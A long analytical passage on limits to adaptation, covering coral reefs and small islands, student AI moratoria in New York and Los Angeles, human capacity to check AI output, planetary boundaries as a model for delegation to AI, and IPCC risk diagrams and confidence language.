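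In *Are there social limits to adaptation to climate change?*, Adger, Dessai and colleagues (2009) argue that limits to adaptation arise within society, depend on ethics, knowledge, culture and attitudes to risk, and can change. Uncertainty about the future need not be a limit, since people can choose measures that would help under several forecasts. But societies tend to undervalue places and cultures, so outsiders may overlook a limit that residents have already experienced.

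This account is convincing for many human limits, but it doesn't extend to ecosystems, because a change in values won't help coral survive hotter water. Another problem is that, if limits depend on what people value, a government could appear to overcome one by persuading islanders to care less about their island. An assessor should therefore record whether a limit moved because people found a new option or because they gave something up.

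### Corals, coastal households and island water

Warm-water corals are the standard example of a hard limit. They get most of their food from algae in their tissue, expel the algae when the water is too warm, and starve if the heat lasts. In 2018 the IPCC projected that reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C of warming and by more than 99% at 2°C. Its 2022 report on impacts listed some reefs among the ecosystems that had already reached or passed hard limits.

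Cleaner water and less fishing can help a reef recover between heatwaves, but nobody can cool the ocean around it. The Global Tipping Points Report of October 2025 estimated that warm-water reefs begin to die back on a large scale at about 1.2°C of global warming (range 1.0°C to 1.5°C). The world had already warmed by about 1.4°C. This is a hard limit for reef managers, although governments can still cut emissions to reduce how far warming exceeds it.

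The IPCC's 2022 report found, with medium confidence, that some coastal households in low-lying parts of Australasia and on small islands had reached a soft limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising a house above the floods costs $12,000 and the family can save $200 a year. Saving enough would take 60 years, but the house will flood regularly in 20. A grant would remove the limit. Without one, the family will lose the house, as they would if raising it were technically impossible.

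Fresh water on small islands is harder to classify. On many atolls, rainwater collects underground in a thin layer that floats on denser seawater. Drought shrinks this layer, and waves that wash over the island contaminate it with salt. The IPCC's 2022 report described limited fresh water as a potential hard limit for small islands above 1.5°C of warming, also with medium confidence.

Islanders can, however, collect rain in tanks, ship water in or desalinate seawater. Malé, the capital of the Maldives, already relies on desalination. The limit is therefore soft if the objective is enough drinking water and the island can pay for equipment and energy. It is much closer to hard if the objective is to keep growing traditional crops in ground that fresh water feeds from below, because desalination may be far too expensive for that.

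Desalination also replaces a slow hazard with the possibility of a sudden one. A fire at Malé's plant in December 2014 left about 100,000 people without running water, and other countries had to send supplies.

### How much researchers know about human limits

The main systematic review is *Global evidence of constraints and limits to human adaptation* by Thomas and colleagues (2021), which covers 1,682 papers. Most of them discuss constraints, which make adaptation harder, rather than limits, at which it fails. Juhola, Bouwer and colleagues (2024) point out in *A new dynamic framework is required to assess adaptation limits* that only about 1% of the reviewed papers give detailed information on limits.

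The most common constraints worldwide were in finance, governance, institutions and policy. Studies generally reported more constraints in small islands and Central and South America than in other regions, and found both soft and hard limits there. Evidence of hard limits was more common for technology, infrastructure and ecosystem-based measures than for other responses. Because there are so few detailed studies, these patterns show where researchers have found limits but are a poor guide to how common limits are.

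Juhola and colleagues write that research on social limits has made little progress in ten years. Hard limits occur mostly in ecosystems, but people face some too, such as the most heat a human body can survive. Juhola and colleagues propose measuring how close a society is to its limits with indicators of basic needs, ecosystems, economic and technological capacity, and governance. They also propose modeling several hazards together, since a community that copes with a flood may not cope if a drought follows. But researchers have not agreed on the thresholds, and different weights for the indicators would probably give very different results.

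The newest assessments add more about coral reefs and adaptation finance than about where the limits to human adaptation lie. The UN Environment Programme's Adaptation Gap Report of October 2025 estimated that developing countries will need $310 billion to $365 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. They received $26 billion in international public finance for it in 2023. The shortfall suggests that many soft limits will persist, even though more funding could ease them.

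### Student use of AI in New York and Los Angeles

A school district can't stop companies from developing chatbots, but it can reduce its students' exposure to them, much as a coastal town can move houses back from the shore. On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions to reduce this exposure.

New York's moratorium lasts for the 2026–27 school year and covers generative AI that students use themselves, from classes for two-year-olds to 8th grade (about age 14). It affects nearly 600,000 students, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026). The city makes exceptions for some students with disabilities and those learning English, and up to 50,000 high school students can join supervised pilots. The Los Angeles moratorium covers students of all ages, but only on district-owned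 devices, as Blume (2026) reports in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*. Teachers in both cities may still use AI.

New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own". The city also wants to protect students' data and their relationships with teachers. A measure may achieve only some of these aims. Blocking chatbots on school laptops keeps data from AI companies during lessons, but it does little for independent thinking if students use a chatbot to write their homework.

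Homework is the most obvious place where the policy could fail. Teachers told Gould (*NYC students face AI ban in new school year*, 2026) that students commonly use AI for homework and that this is hard to prove. Los Angeles had no policy for students' own devices when it announced the moratorium, but it can track what students do while logged in to a school account.

AI is also becoming difficult to separate from ordinary software. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Stanford education researcher Victor Lee says it may be impossible to switch off generative AI for a whole school. Google Search shows AI summaries by default. Los Angeles told students not to interact with them, but students can't unsee an answer once they have read it. New York is removing 38 programs or disabling their AI features, but its schools chancellor acknowledged that others may contain AI, particularly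 as companies update their products.

A supplier can make refusal more expensive. In early November, Google announced that it would turn off AI tools for school students next year unless administrators turned them on. Schools that kept them off would lose Google Search, McNeal (2026) reports in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*. Days later, Google said that schools could disable its Gemini chatbot and keep Search, but the AI features within Search would remain, according to *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026). Los Angeles was reviewing the announcement, as Yu (2026) reports in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*

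None of these obstacles is a hard limit. Students can write essays in class, schools can use another search engine, and contracts can require companies to announce new AI features. But these remedies take money and teachers' time, and the districts may lose patience. New York blocked ChatGPT soon after its release in late 2022 and later reversed the decision.

The restrictions could also work as intended and still harm students. Jean-Claude Brizard, head of the education non-profit Digital Promise, says in Klein's *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (2026) that richer children will learn to use AI at home while poorer ones fall behind. This assumes early use is beneficial. If early use weakens thinking instead, the children with the most access at home may be harmed most. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, with some studies finding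 that AI tutors improve learning and others linking AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking.

New York plans to publish a report on the moratorium and the pilots. To find out whether the policy protects independent thinking, the city would need to test how students perform without access to AI. It would also need to compare them with similar students elsewhere, because all its younger students came under the moratorium at once. The pilots will provide a weak comparison because officials choose the high schools from those that apply.

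### How fast people can check AI output

Human reading speed is a better candidate for a hard limit. A 2019 review by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert put the average for English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute. At an illustrative rate of 50 words a second, an AI system writes in one hour what a person needs 12.5 hours to read. Checking the facts takes longer. An organisation can hire more readers, but it can add AI systems much faster.

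AI can help with the checking. In a hypothetical example, an AI system writes 1,000 reports a day, and 4% contain a serious error. The staff have time to check 100 a day and recognise every error in the reports they read. A second AI system flags 90% of the faulty reports and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| Reports per day | How staff choose 100 to check | Faulty reports | Faulty reports found |
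|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | At random | 40 | 4 |
| 1,000 | From those the AI flags first | 40 | 36 |
| 10,000 | From those the AI flags first | 400 | 43 |

The staff can read all 84 reports that the AI flags out of 1,000, but they are overwhelmed again when it flags 840 out of 10,000. AI assistance has raised the limit roughly tenfold but not removed it. A more accurate checker would raise it further, especially if it could also correct the errors it found.

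The staff would then check the AI's checking, which takes much less reading. If they read 3,000 randomly chosen reports that the AI has passed and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that at most about one in 1,000 is faulty. Reading 100 reports a day, they would need 30 days, whether the system writes 10,000 reports a day or 10 million. But at 10 million a day, one in 1,000 is still 10,000 faulty reports a day, which may be intolerable if each concerns a patient.

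The sample's usefulness also depends on how well the staff who read it can recognise errors. If they lose practice and recognise only half of the errors, they will estimate an error rate half the true one. They could use another AI system to help judge the sample, but it may miss the same errors as the first. Help with checking can therefore extend the limit for years while the loss of human skill slowly moves it back.

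Whether the limit is hard depends on the objective. If a law requires a person to read every report, the limit is hard, because having AI read a report instead would not comply. If the objective is to keep serious errors rare, the limit is soft. Some kinds of work are easier to check than others. For example, a small computer program can verify every step of a mathematical proof in a suitable formal language, so people only have to confirm that the proof is of the right statement. They would still have to read the proof if their objective was to understand it.

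An organisation can also limit its output to the number of reports its staff can check, so human reading speed, though nearly fixed, never makes errors unavoidable by itself. The organisation must choose between speed and human review, and a company whose competitors have given up review may feel that it has no choice. A regulator could remove that pressure by requiring the same checks of every company, so a society can decide how much unchecked output it accepts.

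### How the labels can mislead

Calling a limit hard can excuse inaction. If officials declare an island uninhabitable, lenders may stop financing its houses and the government may stop repairing its water tanks, forcing people to leave sooner than sea-level rise alone would have. A company could similarly describe human review as impossible at its scale when it means that review would cost more than it wants to pay. Anyone who calls a limit hard should have to say which options they considered and why none would work.

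Calling a limit soft can obscure the fact that some people cannot afford to adapt. The family that needs $12,000 to raise its house technically faces a soft limit, but it will still lose the house if nobody pays. Similarly, having students write essays in class is a realistic solution where classes are small and teachers have time to read the essays, but elsewhere it may be a policy that schools cannot carry out.

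An assessor can reduce both problems by giving details along with the label. The entry for the family would state that the family wants to stay in its house, needs $12,000 within 20 years to do so, and can save $4,000 by then. A government can learn more from the $8,000 shortfall than from the word "soft", and the entry leaves open who should pay.

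## Planetary boundaries and the safe operating space

Planetary boundaries apply to humanity as a whole, whereas an adaptation limit depends on who is adapting and what they want to protect. The boundaries mark how far people can alter nine natural processes, such as the climate and the water cycle, before they risk destabilising the planet. Rockström, Steffen and colleagues proposed them in *Planetary Boundaries* (2009) and called the range inside them a "safe operating space for humanity". With a similar boundary, governments could see how much delegation to AI is too much.

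### Thresholds and boundaries

A threshold is a point at which a natural system changes abruptly, and it exists whether or not anyone knows where it is. A boundary is a value that people set at what they consider a safe distance from the threshold.

To set a boundary, researchers first choose a control variable, the measured quantity that the boundary will limit. Rockström and colleagues wanted variables that applied to the whole process, tracked its changes reliably and had good data available. Some of the variables they chose measure a cause, such as the phosphorus that reaches the ocean, and others measure an effect, such as the rate at which species go extinct.

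They also needed a reference state, and chose the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years since the last ice age. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the global temperature varied by only about 0.5°C in either direction from the beginnings of farming to the Industrial Revolution. The Holocene is also the only state of the planet in which civilisations have existed.

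The last step is to estimate the range in which a threshold or a dangerous level could lie and place the boundary at its cautious end. If a lake might turn murky anywhere between 20 and 50 units of phosphorus (invented numbers), the boundary is 20. Richardson and colleagues call this range the "zone of increasing risk". The high-risk zone is above it.

The table shows one control variable for each process, though several processes have a second. The values come from *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues, 2025).

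| Process | Control variable | Boundary | High-risk line | 2025 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | 350 | 450 | 423 |
| Biosphere integrity | Plant growth that people harvest or prevent, relative to preindustrial growth | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Land system change | Original forest remaining | 75% | 54% | 59% |
| Freshwater change | Land where people have disturbed river flow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% |
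| Nutrient flows | Nitrogen fixed for farming (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 82 | 165 |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation, which shows how easily corals and shellfish can build skeletons and shells | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.84 |
| Aerosols | Difference in haze between the northern and southern hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Ozone depletion | Ozone in the stratosphere (Dobson units) | 277 | 263 | 285.7 |
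| Novel entities | Synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety tests | 0% | none | above 0%, exact share unknown |

For forest, aragonite and ozone, lower values are worse.

### Carbon dioxide

Before the Industrial Revolution, the air contained about 280 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. Rockström and colleagues based their boundary partly on a study of the past 65 million years, which suggested that the planet was largely ice-free until carbon dioxide fell to about 450 ppm, give or take 100. The threshold for losing some of the large ice sheets could therefore be between 350 and 550 ppm, and they set the boundary at 350. Thompson (2026) reports in *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them* that the world passed that level in 1987.

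*Planetary boundaries* (Steffen, Richardson and colleagues, 2015) kept the carbon dioxide boundary at 350 ppm but lowered the upper limit of the range, where high risk begins, from 550 to 450 ppm. The new range corresponds to roughly 1°C to 2°C of warming. The latest value, from September 2026, is 426 ppm, which is 76% of the way from the boundary to the upper limit. Under the original limit, it would be only 38% of the way. If carbon dioxide keeps rising by 2 to 3 ppm a year, it will reach 450 ppm in 8 to 12 years.

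Scientists already place climate change in the high-risk zone because of its second control variable, radiative forcing. This is the change in the planet's energy balance due to human activity, including the effects of methane and other gases. In 2025 it was 2.97 watts per square metre, about twice the high-risk line of 1.5.

### Seven of nine

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) reports that people have crossed seven of the nine boundaries, the same number as in 2025. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and novel entities are in the high-risk zone. Land, fresh water and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk. Only ozone and aerosols are still within their boundaries, and ozone is recovering because governments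 agreed to ban the chemicals that were destroying it.

Crossing a boundary raises the risk of disaster but does not make it certain. Richardson compares it to high blood pressure, which raises the risk of a heart attack.

The count was three in 2009, four in 2015 and six in 2023, but this overstates how quickly conditions have worsened. Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026), an interactive guide made with the Potsdam Institute's support, warns that a reading can move "because the science moved rather than because the planet did". All three boundaries added to the count since 2015 involve a new or revised definition:

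- **Novel entities** had no numerical boundary before.
- **Fresh water** was safe as long as researchers measured total consumption, about 1,700 cubic kilometres a year against a limit of 4,000. When they switched to the share of land with unusual river flow or soil moisture, they found that people had crossed the boundary by 1929.
- **Ocean acidification** had a boundary of about 2.75 in 2023. The 2025 value of 2.84 would have been safe by that standard, but the boundary is now 2.86.

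The count of crossed boundaries is a poor guide to trends, which are clearer in a single variable measured the same way throughout, such as carbon dioxide. The ocean is still becoming more acidic, though, and the new measure of fresh water is probably better than the old one. The count may grow again, because a study in *Science* in November 2026 proposed a tenth boundary, for ice, snow and frozen ground, and found that the world has already left the safe range or is committed to leaving it.

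### Processes without a global threshold

In 2012, Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, argued that six of the nine processes have no global threshold. They said that clearing a forest in Brazil or draining a river in Spain does local damage, but that there is no worldwide total at which the planet suddenly changes.

Rockström and colleagues, who created the framework, acknowledged much of this from the start. They called a global threshold for land use "unlikely", but included land use and similar processes because gradual losses can add up and can bring thresholds elsewhere closer. Clearing forests, for example, reduces carbon storage, which speeds up warming. Richardson and colleagues likewise write that boundaries do not mark single thresholds.

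This is a good reason to monitor land and water, but it does not explain why a boundary should be set at one level rather than slightly higher. The scientists have also added to the confusion. The glossary in Sakschewski and colleagues' report defines planetary boundaries as "thresholds", a reading that Richardson and colleagues reject.

### Who chooses the level

Even where a threshold probably exists, how far to stay from it is a value judgement. Rockström and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their figure for ocean acidification as a "subjective value". They maintain that the thresholds themselves do not depend on anyone's preferences.

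That distinction is sound, but the judgement can determine whether a boundary counts as crossed. A more risk-tolerant group could have set the carbon dioxide boundary at 450 ppm, the midpoint of the original range, and the world would not yet have crossed it. Scientists can estimate how much more dangerous 450 ppm is than 350 ppm, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

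### Local harm and unequal shares

A global figure can look safe while people in some regions suffer. The global aerosol variable is within its boundary, but haze over southern Asia measures about 0.3 to 0.35 on a related scale, above the regional boundary of 0.25 that scientists set to protect the monsoon. The Americas retain about 84% of their potential tropical forest, while Asia retains only 38%.

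Steffen and colleagues added regional boundaries for several processes to account for regional differences. The newer water variable also counts local disturbances before combining them, so a wet region can no longer cancel out a dry one. These changes address most of the objection about local harm.

Planetary boundaries do not show who uses up the safe space. In 2020, the anthropologist Jason Hickel divided the emissions compatible with 350 ppm of atmospheric carbon dioxide equally among the world's people. He calculated that by 2015 the United States was responsible for 40% of the emissions above these equal shares, and the Global North as a whole for 92%. Rockström and colleagues had described their framework as only a first step and left societies to choose how to develop within the boundaries.

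In a 2012 paper for Oxfam, the economist Kate Raworth added a minimum standard for people's lives to the planetary boundaries. She drew the boundaries as an outer ring and this minimum, the "social foundation", as an inner one. The space between the rings gives the model its name, the doughnut. The foundation covers needs such as food, health, education and a political voice. A 2018 study of about 150 countries found none that met its people's basic needs at a level of resource use that the whole world could sustain.

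In 2023, Rockström and other members of the Earth Commission, an international group of scientists, published separate "safe" and "just" boundaries. For warming, the safe boundary is 1.5°C, but the just one is 1°C, because tens of millions of people already face dangerous heat and humidity at that level.

Meeting everyone's needs could put more pressure on the planet. Some of the same researchers estimated that giving everyone minimum access to food, water, energy and infrastructure in 2018 would have increased various environmental pressures by 2–26%. The richest 1–4% of people caused about as much pressure, so the conflict between the two rings depends heavily on how people share resources.

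### A trial boundary for delegation to AI

Like a planetary boundary, a boundary for delegation needs a control variable, a reference state, evidence of a threshold, and a scale at which totals are meaningful. The illustrative boundary below uses invented numbers.

One possible control variable is the share of consequential decisions that no person could still make without AI, to the usual standard and in time. A decision is consequential if getting it wrong could seriously harm someone. This variable measures lost human ability rather than AI use, so a hospital whose doctors could still read every scan themselves would score zero, even if it used AI for all of them.

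The reference state is hard to define because the share was above zero long before modern AI. No driver can pump the brakes as fast as an anti-lock system, and no bank clerk could check millions of card payments for fraud within seconds. People never made most of these decisions, so automating more decisions like these would raise the share without anyone losing a skill. An assessor could count only decisions that people still made in, for example, 2019, but that list would become outdated as work changed.

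The case for some reference state of this kind is reasonable. Farms and cities developed in the Holocene climate, and today's institutions developed while people could make most of the important decisions themselves. Kulveit and colleagues' argument that societies serve people because they need them also supports this case. But the Holocene climate was stable for thousands of years, whereas people have been handing decisions to machines for decades, often with good results, so no particular past year stands out as the safe one.

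**Evidence of a threshold** is weaker still. The capability threshold in Park and colleagues' model is untested, and it concerns how good AI is, not how many decisions people can no longer make. Local thresholds are plausible. For example, recovering a skill becomes much slower once the last people who can teach it have retired. But nobody has shown that such losses combine into a threshold for a whole society.

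Without that evidence, the cautious rule is unhelpful. If researchers believed the threshold lay between 20% and 60%, they would set the boundary at 20%. If it could lie anywhere from 0% to 100%, they would have to set the boundary at zero, which would rule out even anti-lock brakes. They would be choosing zero because they know so little about the threshold, rather than because they had evidence that any delegation is dangerous.

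**The scale** causes the clearest failure. Suppose a country makes ten million consequential decisions a year, of three kinds.

| Decision | Number per year | Share no person could take unaided | Number no person could take unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer loans | 9,000,000 | 20% | 1,800,000 |
| Emergency hospital admissions | 900,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| Controlling the power grid | 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 |
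| Total | 10,000,000 | 19.4% | 1,940,000 |

If the country lost all remaining ability to run its grid by hand, the total would rise by only half a percentage point, to 19.9%. If the share for loans rose from 20% to 21%, the total would rise by 0.9 points. A slight decline among loan officers would therefore count as worse on the control variable than the loss of every grid operator. Weighting decisions by importance would help, but someone would have to decide how many loan decisions equal one grid decision.

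Geography also makes it harder to set a global boundary for human skills. A single global figure makes sense for carbon dioxide because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, but skilled grid operators in Norway can't help Peru during an outage.

### A total that does add up

A national total makes more sense for the influence that people gain from doing work others need. Labour's share of national income is one candidate. Economists already measure it, dollars can be added together, and the long-stable US share of about 60% can serve as a rough reference state.

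It still lacks a threshold, because nobody knows at what share a government would begin to neglect its workers. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker unions. Governments could watch for a long decline, but they have no good basis yet for setting the threshold at 50% or 40%.

### Minimum capacities by sector

The planetary boundaries idea can still be applied to AI as a minimum human capacity for each essential service. Regulators would decide what has to keep running without AI, and for how long, then work out how many people that takes. They would not need to find a threshold for society as a whole.

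Suppose a grid control room must be able to operate without AI indefinitely, with two people on duty at all times. That is 2 × 24 × 7 = 336 hours of work a week. If each operator works 35 hours, the room needs 9.6 operators, or about 12 after adding 20% for illness and leave. The minimum would then be 12 people who regularly pass a test of working without AI. If each works for 30 years, the room needs only one new operator every two and a half years, too few to justify a training course. Ten control rooms could share a course that trains four people a year.

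A minimum of this kind resembles Raworth's social foundation more than a planetary boundary, because it protects something people need instead of capping what they do. One precedent comes from the US Naval Academy, which in the late 1990s stopped requiring students to learn to navigate by the stars. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation.

The boundary for novel entities suggests an additional rule. Richardson and colleagues could not say how many synthetic chemicals the planet can tolerate, so they set the limit at zero untested ones. Regulators could similarly require that no essential service depend on AI until the service has tested how it would cope without it. This rule would allow any amount of delegation that passes the test. It would also share a weakness of chemical safety tests, which often examine substances one at a time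 and miss the effects of mixtures. A hospital may pass its drill because the grid still supplies power, and the grid may pass because a hospital can still treat its injured workers. Both could fail in an AI outage that hits them together, so some drills would have to cover several services at once.

Setting the minimum would still involve value judgements. Keeping enough operators to prevent any blackout costs more than keeping enough to restore power within a day, and voters may reasonably disagree about which to pay for. Companies might also treat the minimum as a target. In 2018, the ecologists Montoya, Donohue and Pimm similarly warned that planetary boundaries for biodiversity could encourage people to accept damage short of a supposedly safe limit. A company with 40 grid operators could cite a minimum of 12 as grounds for dismissing 28. The power supply might remain as secure, but the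 rule would not have protected the dismissed operators' jobs or whatever influence those jobs gave them.

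## Risk levels and calibrated language in IPCC reports

Like the planetary boundaries, the IPCC's "burning embers" diagrams sort risks into levels. Each diagram has one column for each kind of risk, and its vertical axis usually shows global warming. As warming increases, a column's colour changes from white (undetectable risk) to yellow (moderate), then red (high) and purple (very high). Groups of experts judge where the colours change, so an ember diagram does not need a frequency for each risk, unlike the event table for the coastal town.

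### The 2022 diagram

The IPCC first published such a diagram in 2001, to help governments decide how much climate change would be dangerous. According to *Burning Embers*, by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, its designers used colours similar to those of a traffic light but left out green because it might suggest safety. They sorted the risks into five "reasons for concern". The table gives the latest version, from *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2022 report on impacts. Each range shows the warming in °C at which a transition begins and ends, followed by the experts' confidence.

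| Reason for concern | Undetectable to moderate | Moderate to high | High to very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | 0.4–0.7 (very high) | 0.7–1.2 (very high) | 1.2–2.0 (high) |
| Extreme weather | 0.5–0.7 (very high) | 1.0–1.5 (high) | 1.8–2.5 (medium) |
| Uneven distribution of impacts | 0.7–1.0 (high) | 1.5–2.0 (medium to high) | 2.0–3.5 (medium) |
| Global total of impacts | 1.0–1.5 (medium) | 1.5–2.5 (medium) | 2.5–4.5 (medium) |
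| Large-scale singular events, such as the loss of an ice sheet | 0.7–1.0 (high) | 1.5–2.5 (medium) | 2.5–4.0 (low) |

A risk is moderate only if researchers have detected harm and attributed it to climate change with at least medium confidence. It is high if the harm is severe and widespread. For very high risk, the experts also consider whether the harm is irreversible and whether people or nature can still adapt.

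The first row covers systems such as coral reefs and Arctic sea ice. Its first transition begins at 0.4°C because that was roughly the level of warming in the 1980s, when researchers first detected damage to reefs. The best estimate for the transition to high risk is 0.9°C, the level of warming during the marine heatwaves of 2014–2017. Half of the shallow-water coral on the northern and central Great Barrier Reef died in 2015 and 2016, and in 2018 new coral settled at only 11% of the usual rate. The transition to very high risk relies more on projections. In one study of 34,000 insect species, 18% would lose more than half their range at 2°C of warming, compared with 6% at 1.5°C.

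The same colour can stand for harm on very different time scales. The experts judged the risk from ice sheets mainly by how far the sea would rise over 2,000 years, whereas much of the high risk from extreme weather concerns damage people can already see. The diagram also shows risk with little or no adaptation beyond today's, as the IPCC states in a caption.

### How the experts decide

The IPCC's *Chapter 16 Supplementary Material* describes the procedure and lists between five and ten experts for each reason for concern. Each group first agreed on which risks its reason for concern covered and received a shared set of studies. Each expert then worked alone, giving a lower bound, a best estimate and an upper bound for every transition. A facilitator circulated the answers without names, and the group then discussed them openly online and agreed on one set of values.

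Having the experts work alone first makes it harder for one confident person to sway the others, though the open discussion brings back some of that pressure. Zommers and colleagues had recommended a moderator who was neither a chapter author nor one of the experts. The 2022 assessment did not fully follow this advice, since one of its three facilitators was a chapter author and led one of the expert teams.

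Experts' estimates do not always converge. For a 2019 diagram about the stability of food supplies, experts gave two rounds of private estimates. These moved closer together for two of the three transitions between risk levels but hardly changed for the transition from moderate to high risk. The experts could have agreed on a narrower range. Narrower ranges are more useful to governments, but experts usually have less confidence in them.

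### Lower thresholds in later reports

Most transitions have moved to lower levels of warming since 2001. For unique and threatened systems, the IPCC put the transition from moderate to high risk at about 1.6°C in 2014, 1.5°C in 2018 and 0.9°C in 2022. The world had warmed by about 1°C by 2018, so the 2022 revision moved this transition from the future to the past. For large-scale singular events, the same transition fell from about 5.5°C in 2001 to 2°C in 2022, largely because of new evidence about ice sheets.

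Zommers and colleagues think that better science explains most of the changes, although they did not test this fully. The definitions and the chapter authors changed too. In 2014 the IPCC placed the risks from extreme weather at slightly higher temperatures, probably in part because it had begun to require attribution for a moderate rating. Only two of the 19 people who wrote the relevant chapter in 2007 had worked on its predecessor. Anyone comparing two diagrams therefore has to check whether the criteria stayed the same before concluding that scientists have become more worried.

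### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC uses the confidence levels in the table throughout its reports. Confidence is one of two scales that Chen and colleagues describe, and it expresses how well supported a finding is, from very low to very high. Authors judge it from the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and from how far the sources agree (low, medium or high). Low confidence in a finding does not imply high confidence in its opposite.

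Likelihood is a probability, and each term has a fixed range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% |
| Very likely | at least 90% |
| Likely | at least 66% |
| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

Some IPCC sentences use both the likelihood and confidence scales. The IPCC calls it "virtually certain" that the sea was higher than today during the warm period about 125,000 years ago, "likely by 5–10 m (medium confidence)". "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99%, and "likely" means a probability of at least 66% that the difference was between 5 and 10 metres. "Medium confidence" describes the evidence for that range. Authors normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, so they add the label here to warn readers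 that it is lower. The likelihood and confidence ratings cannot be multiplied into a single probability.

Readers often misunderstand these terms. Chen and colleagues cite a survey with 10,792 responses from 24 countries, in which people read high-likelihood statements as less probable than the IPCC meant and low-likelihood statements as more probable, even when shown the IPCC's guidance. In another study, British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the official meanings, and those of Chinese readers using a translation differed much more. A third study found that people take a wide range as a sign that scientists know little, although a wide range is more likely to contain the true value.

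One proposed remedy is to print the numbers beside the words every time. Chen and colleagues call this impractical for the IPCC because its reports contain so many such statements. It would be easier in a short assessment with a few dozen main findings.

### Storylines

Neither scale has a term for deep uncertainty, in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how probable the outcomes are or how to value them. For some of these cases the IPCC uses physical climate storylines, which describe a plausible and physically consistent course of events without giving it a probability.

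The IPCC's 2021 report used a storyline for sea level in which floating ice shelves around Antarctica break up early, the ice behind them flows faster into the sea, and exposed ice cliffs collapse. With very high emissions, the sea could then rise by almost 2 metres by 2100, about twice the upper end of the IPCC's main range. A port authority can't calculate an expected loss from this storyline, but it can check whether engineers could raise its sea wall in time. Scientists can also monitor the ice shelves for early breakup, the first step in the storyline.

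A storyline can mislead because added detail makes it more vivid, while each extra step makes it less probable. Physics rules out some climate storylines. Kasirzadeh's scenario of a collapse in 2040 has a similar form, but no theory of society is good enough to rule out its steps. Such scenarios are useful for finding weak points, such as a power grid that nobody can run by hand, but they are poor evidence of how probable a collapse is.

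### The International AI Safety Report

The closest counterpart to an IPCC assessment for AI is the International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It covers loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The experts described wide disagreement about how likely this is. They judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant areas. On human autonomy, they cited early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people too quick to accept its output.

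The report states these findings in ordinary language rather than on a fixed scale. In IPCC terms, agreement on the likelihood of loss of control is low, so an IPCC author would probably not give a likelihood either. Describing the disagreement is reasonable and more informative than saying "possible". The IPCC would probably rate the evidence for the finding on autonomy as limited, because most of the studies are short and recent.

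A fixed scale would be most useful for comparing findings. "Early evidence" could mean two small experiments or ten large ones, so readers of the next edition will struggle to tell whether the case has grown stronger. AI findings also need a date more than most climate findings do. The report appeared in February 2026, and AI models have improved so much since then that its judgement of their capabilities may no longer hold.

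### An ember diagram for delegation

The IPCC has drawn some ember diagrams with sea level or carbon dioxide on the axis instead of temperature. The hypothetical diagram below uses the ambulance dispatch centres again as its example. Its axis is the share of emergency calls for which AI sets the priority and no dispatcher makes a separate assessment. All the numbers are invented, and the brackets again show confidence.

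| Risk | Undetectable to moderate | Moderate to high | High to very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers lose unaided skill | 30–50% (medium) | 60–80% (low) | 90–100% (low) |
| Patients come to harm in an AI outage | 40–60% (medium) | 70–85% (low) | 90–100% (low) |
| Staff lose influence over the service | 50–90% (low) | No judgement | No judgement |

Moderate again requires harm that researchers have detected and attributed, here to AI. High means severe harm in most centres, and very high means harm that would take more than five years to reverse even with enough money. At 55%, the risk to skill would be moderate and the risk from an outage would be approaching moderate. At 20%, all three columns would be white. White would mean only that nobody had shown any harm, and nobody could have shown it if no centre had tested its staff without AI.

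Public debate about AI more often uses the probability of a catastrophe by a given year, which combines how dangerous a level of AI adoption would be with how soon society will reach it. Suppose two experts agree that delegating 80% of a society's important decisions would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. One sees a 90% chance of reaching that level by 2040 and the other a 20% chance. If they ignore all other routes to catastrophe, the first will report a 9% risk and the second 2%, although they disagree only about the speed of adoption. An ember diagram leaves out the date, so it would show their agreement. It also shows harm well short of catastrophe, and its axis measures something governments and employers can influence.

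Leaving out the date also leaves out the speed of a change, which affects how well people can adapt. Zommers and colleagues name this as a limitation of using temperature alone. The limitation may matter more for AI. A service has time to adjust its training if it reaches 60% over 20 years, but not if it gets there in eight months.

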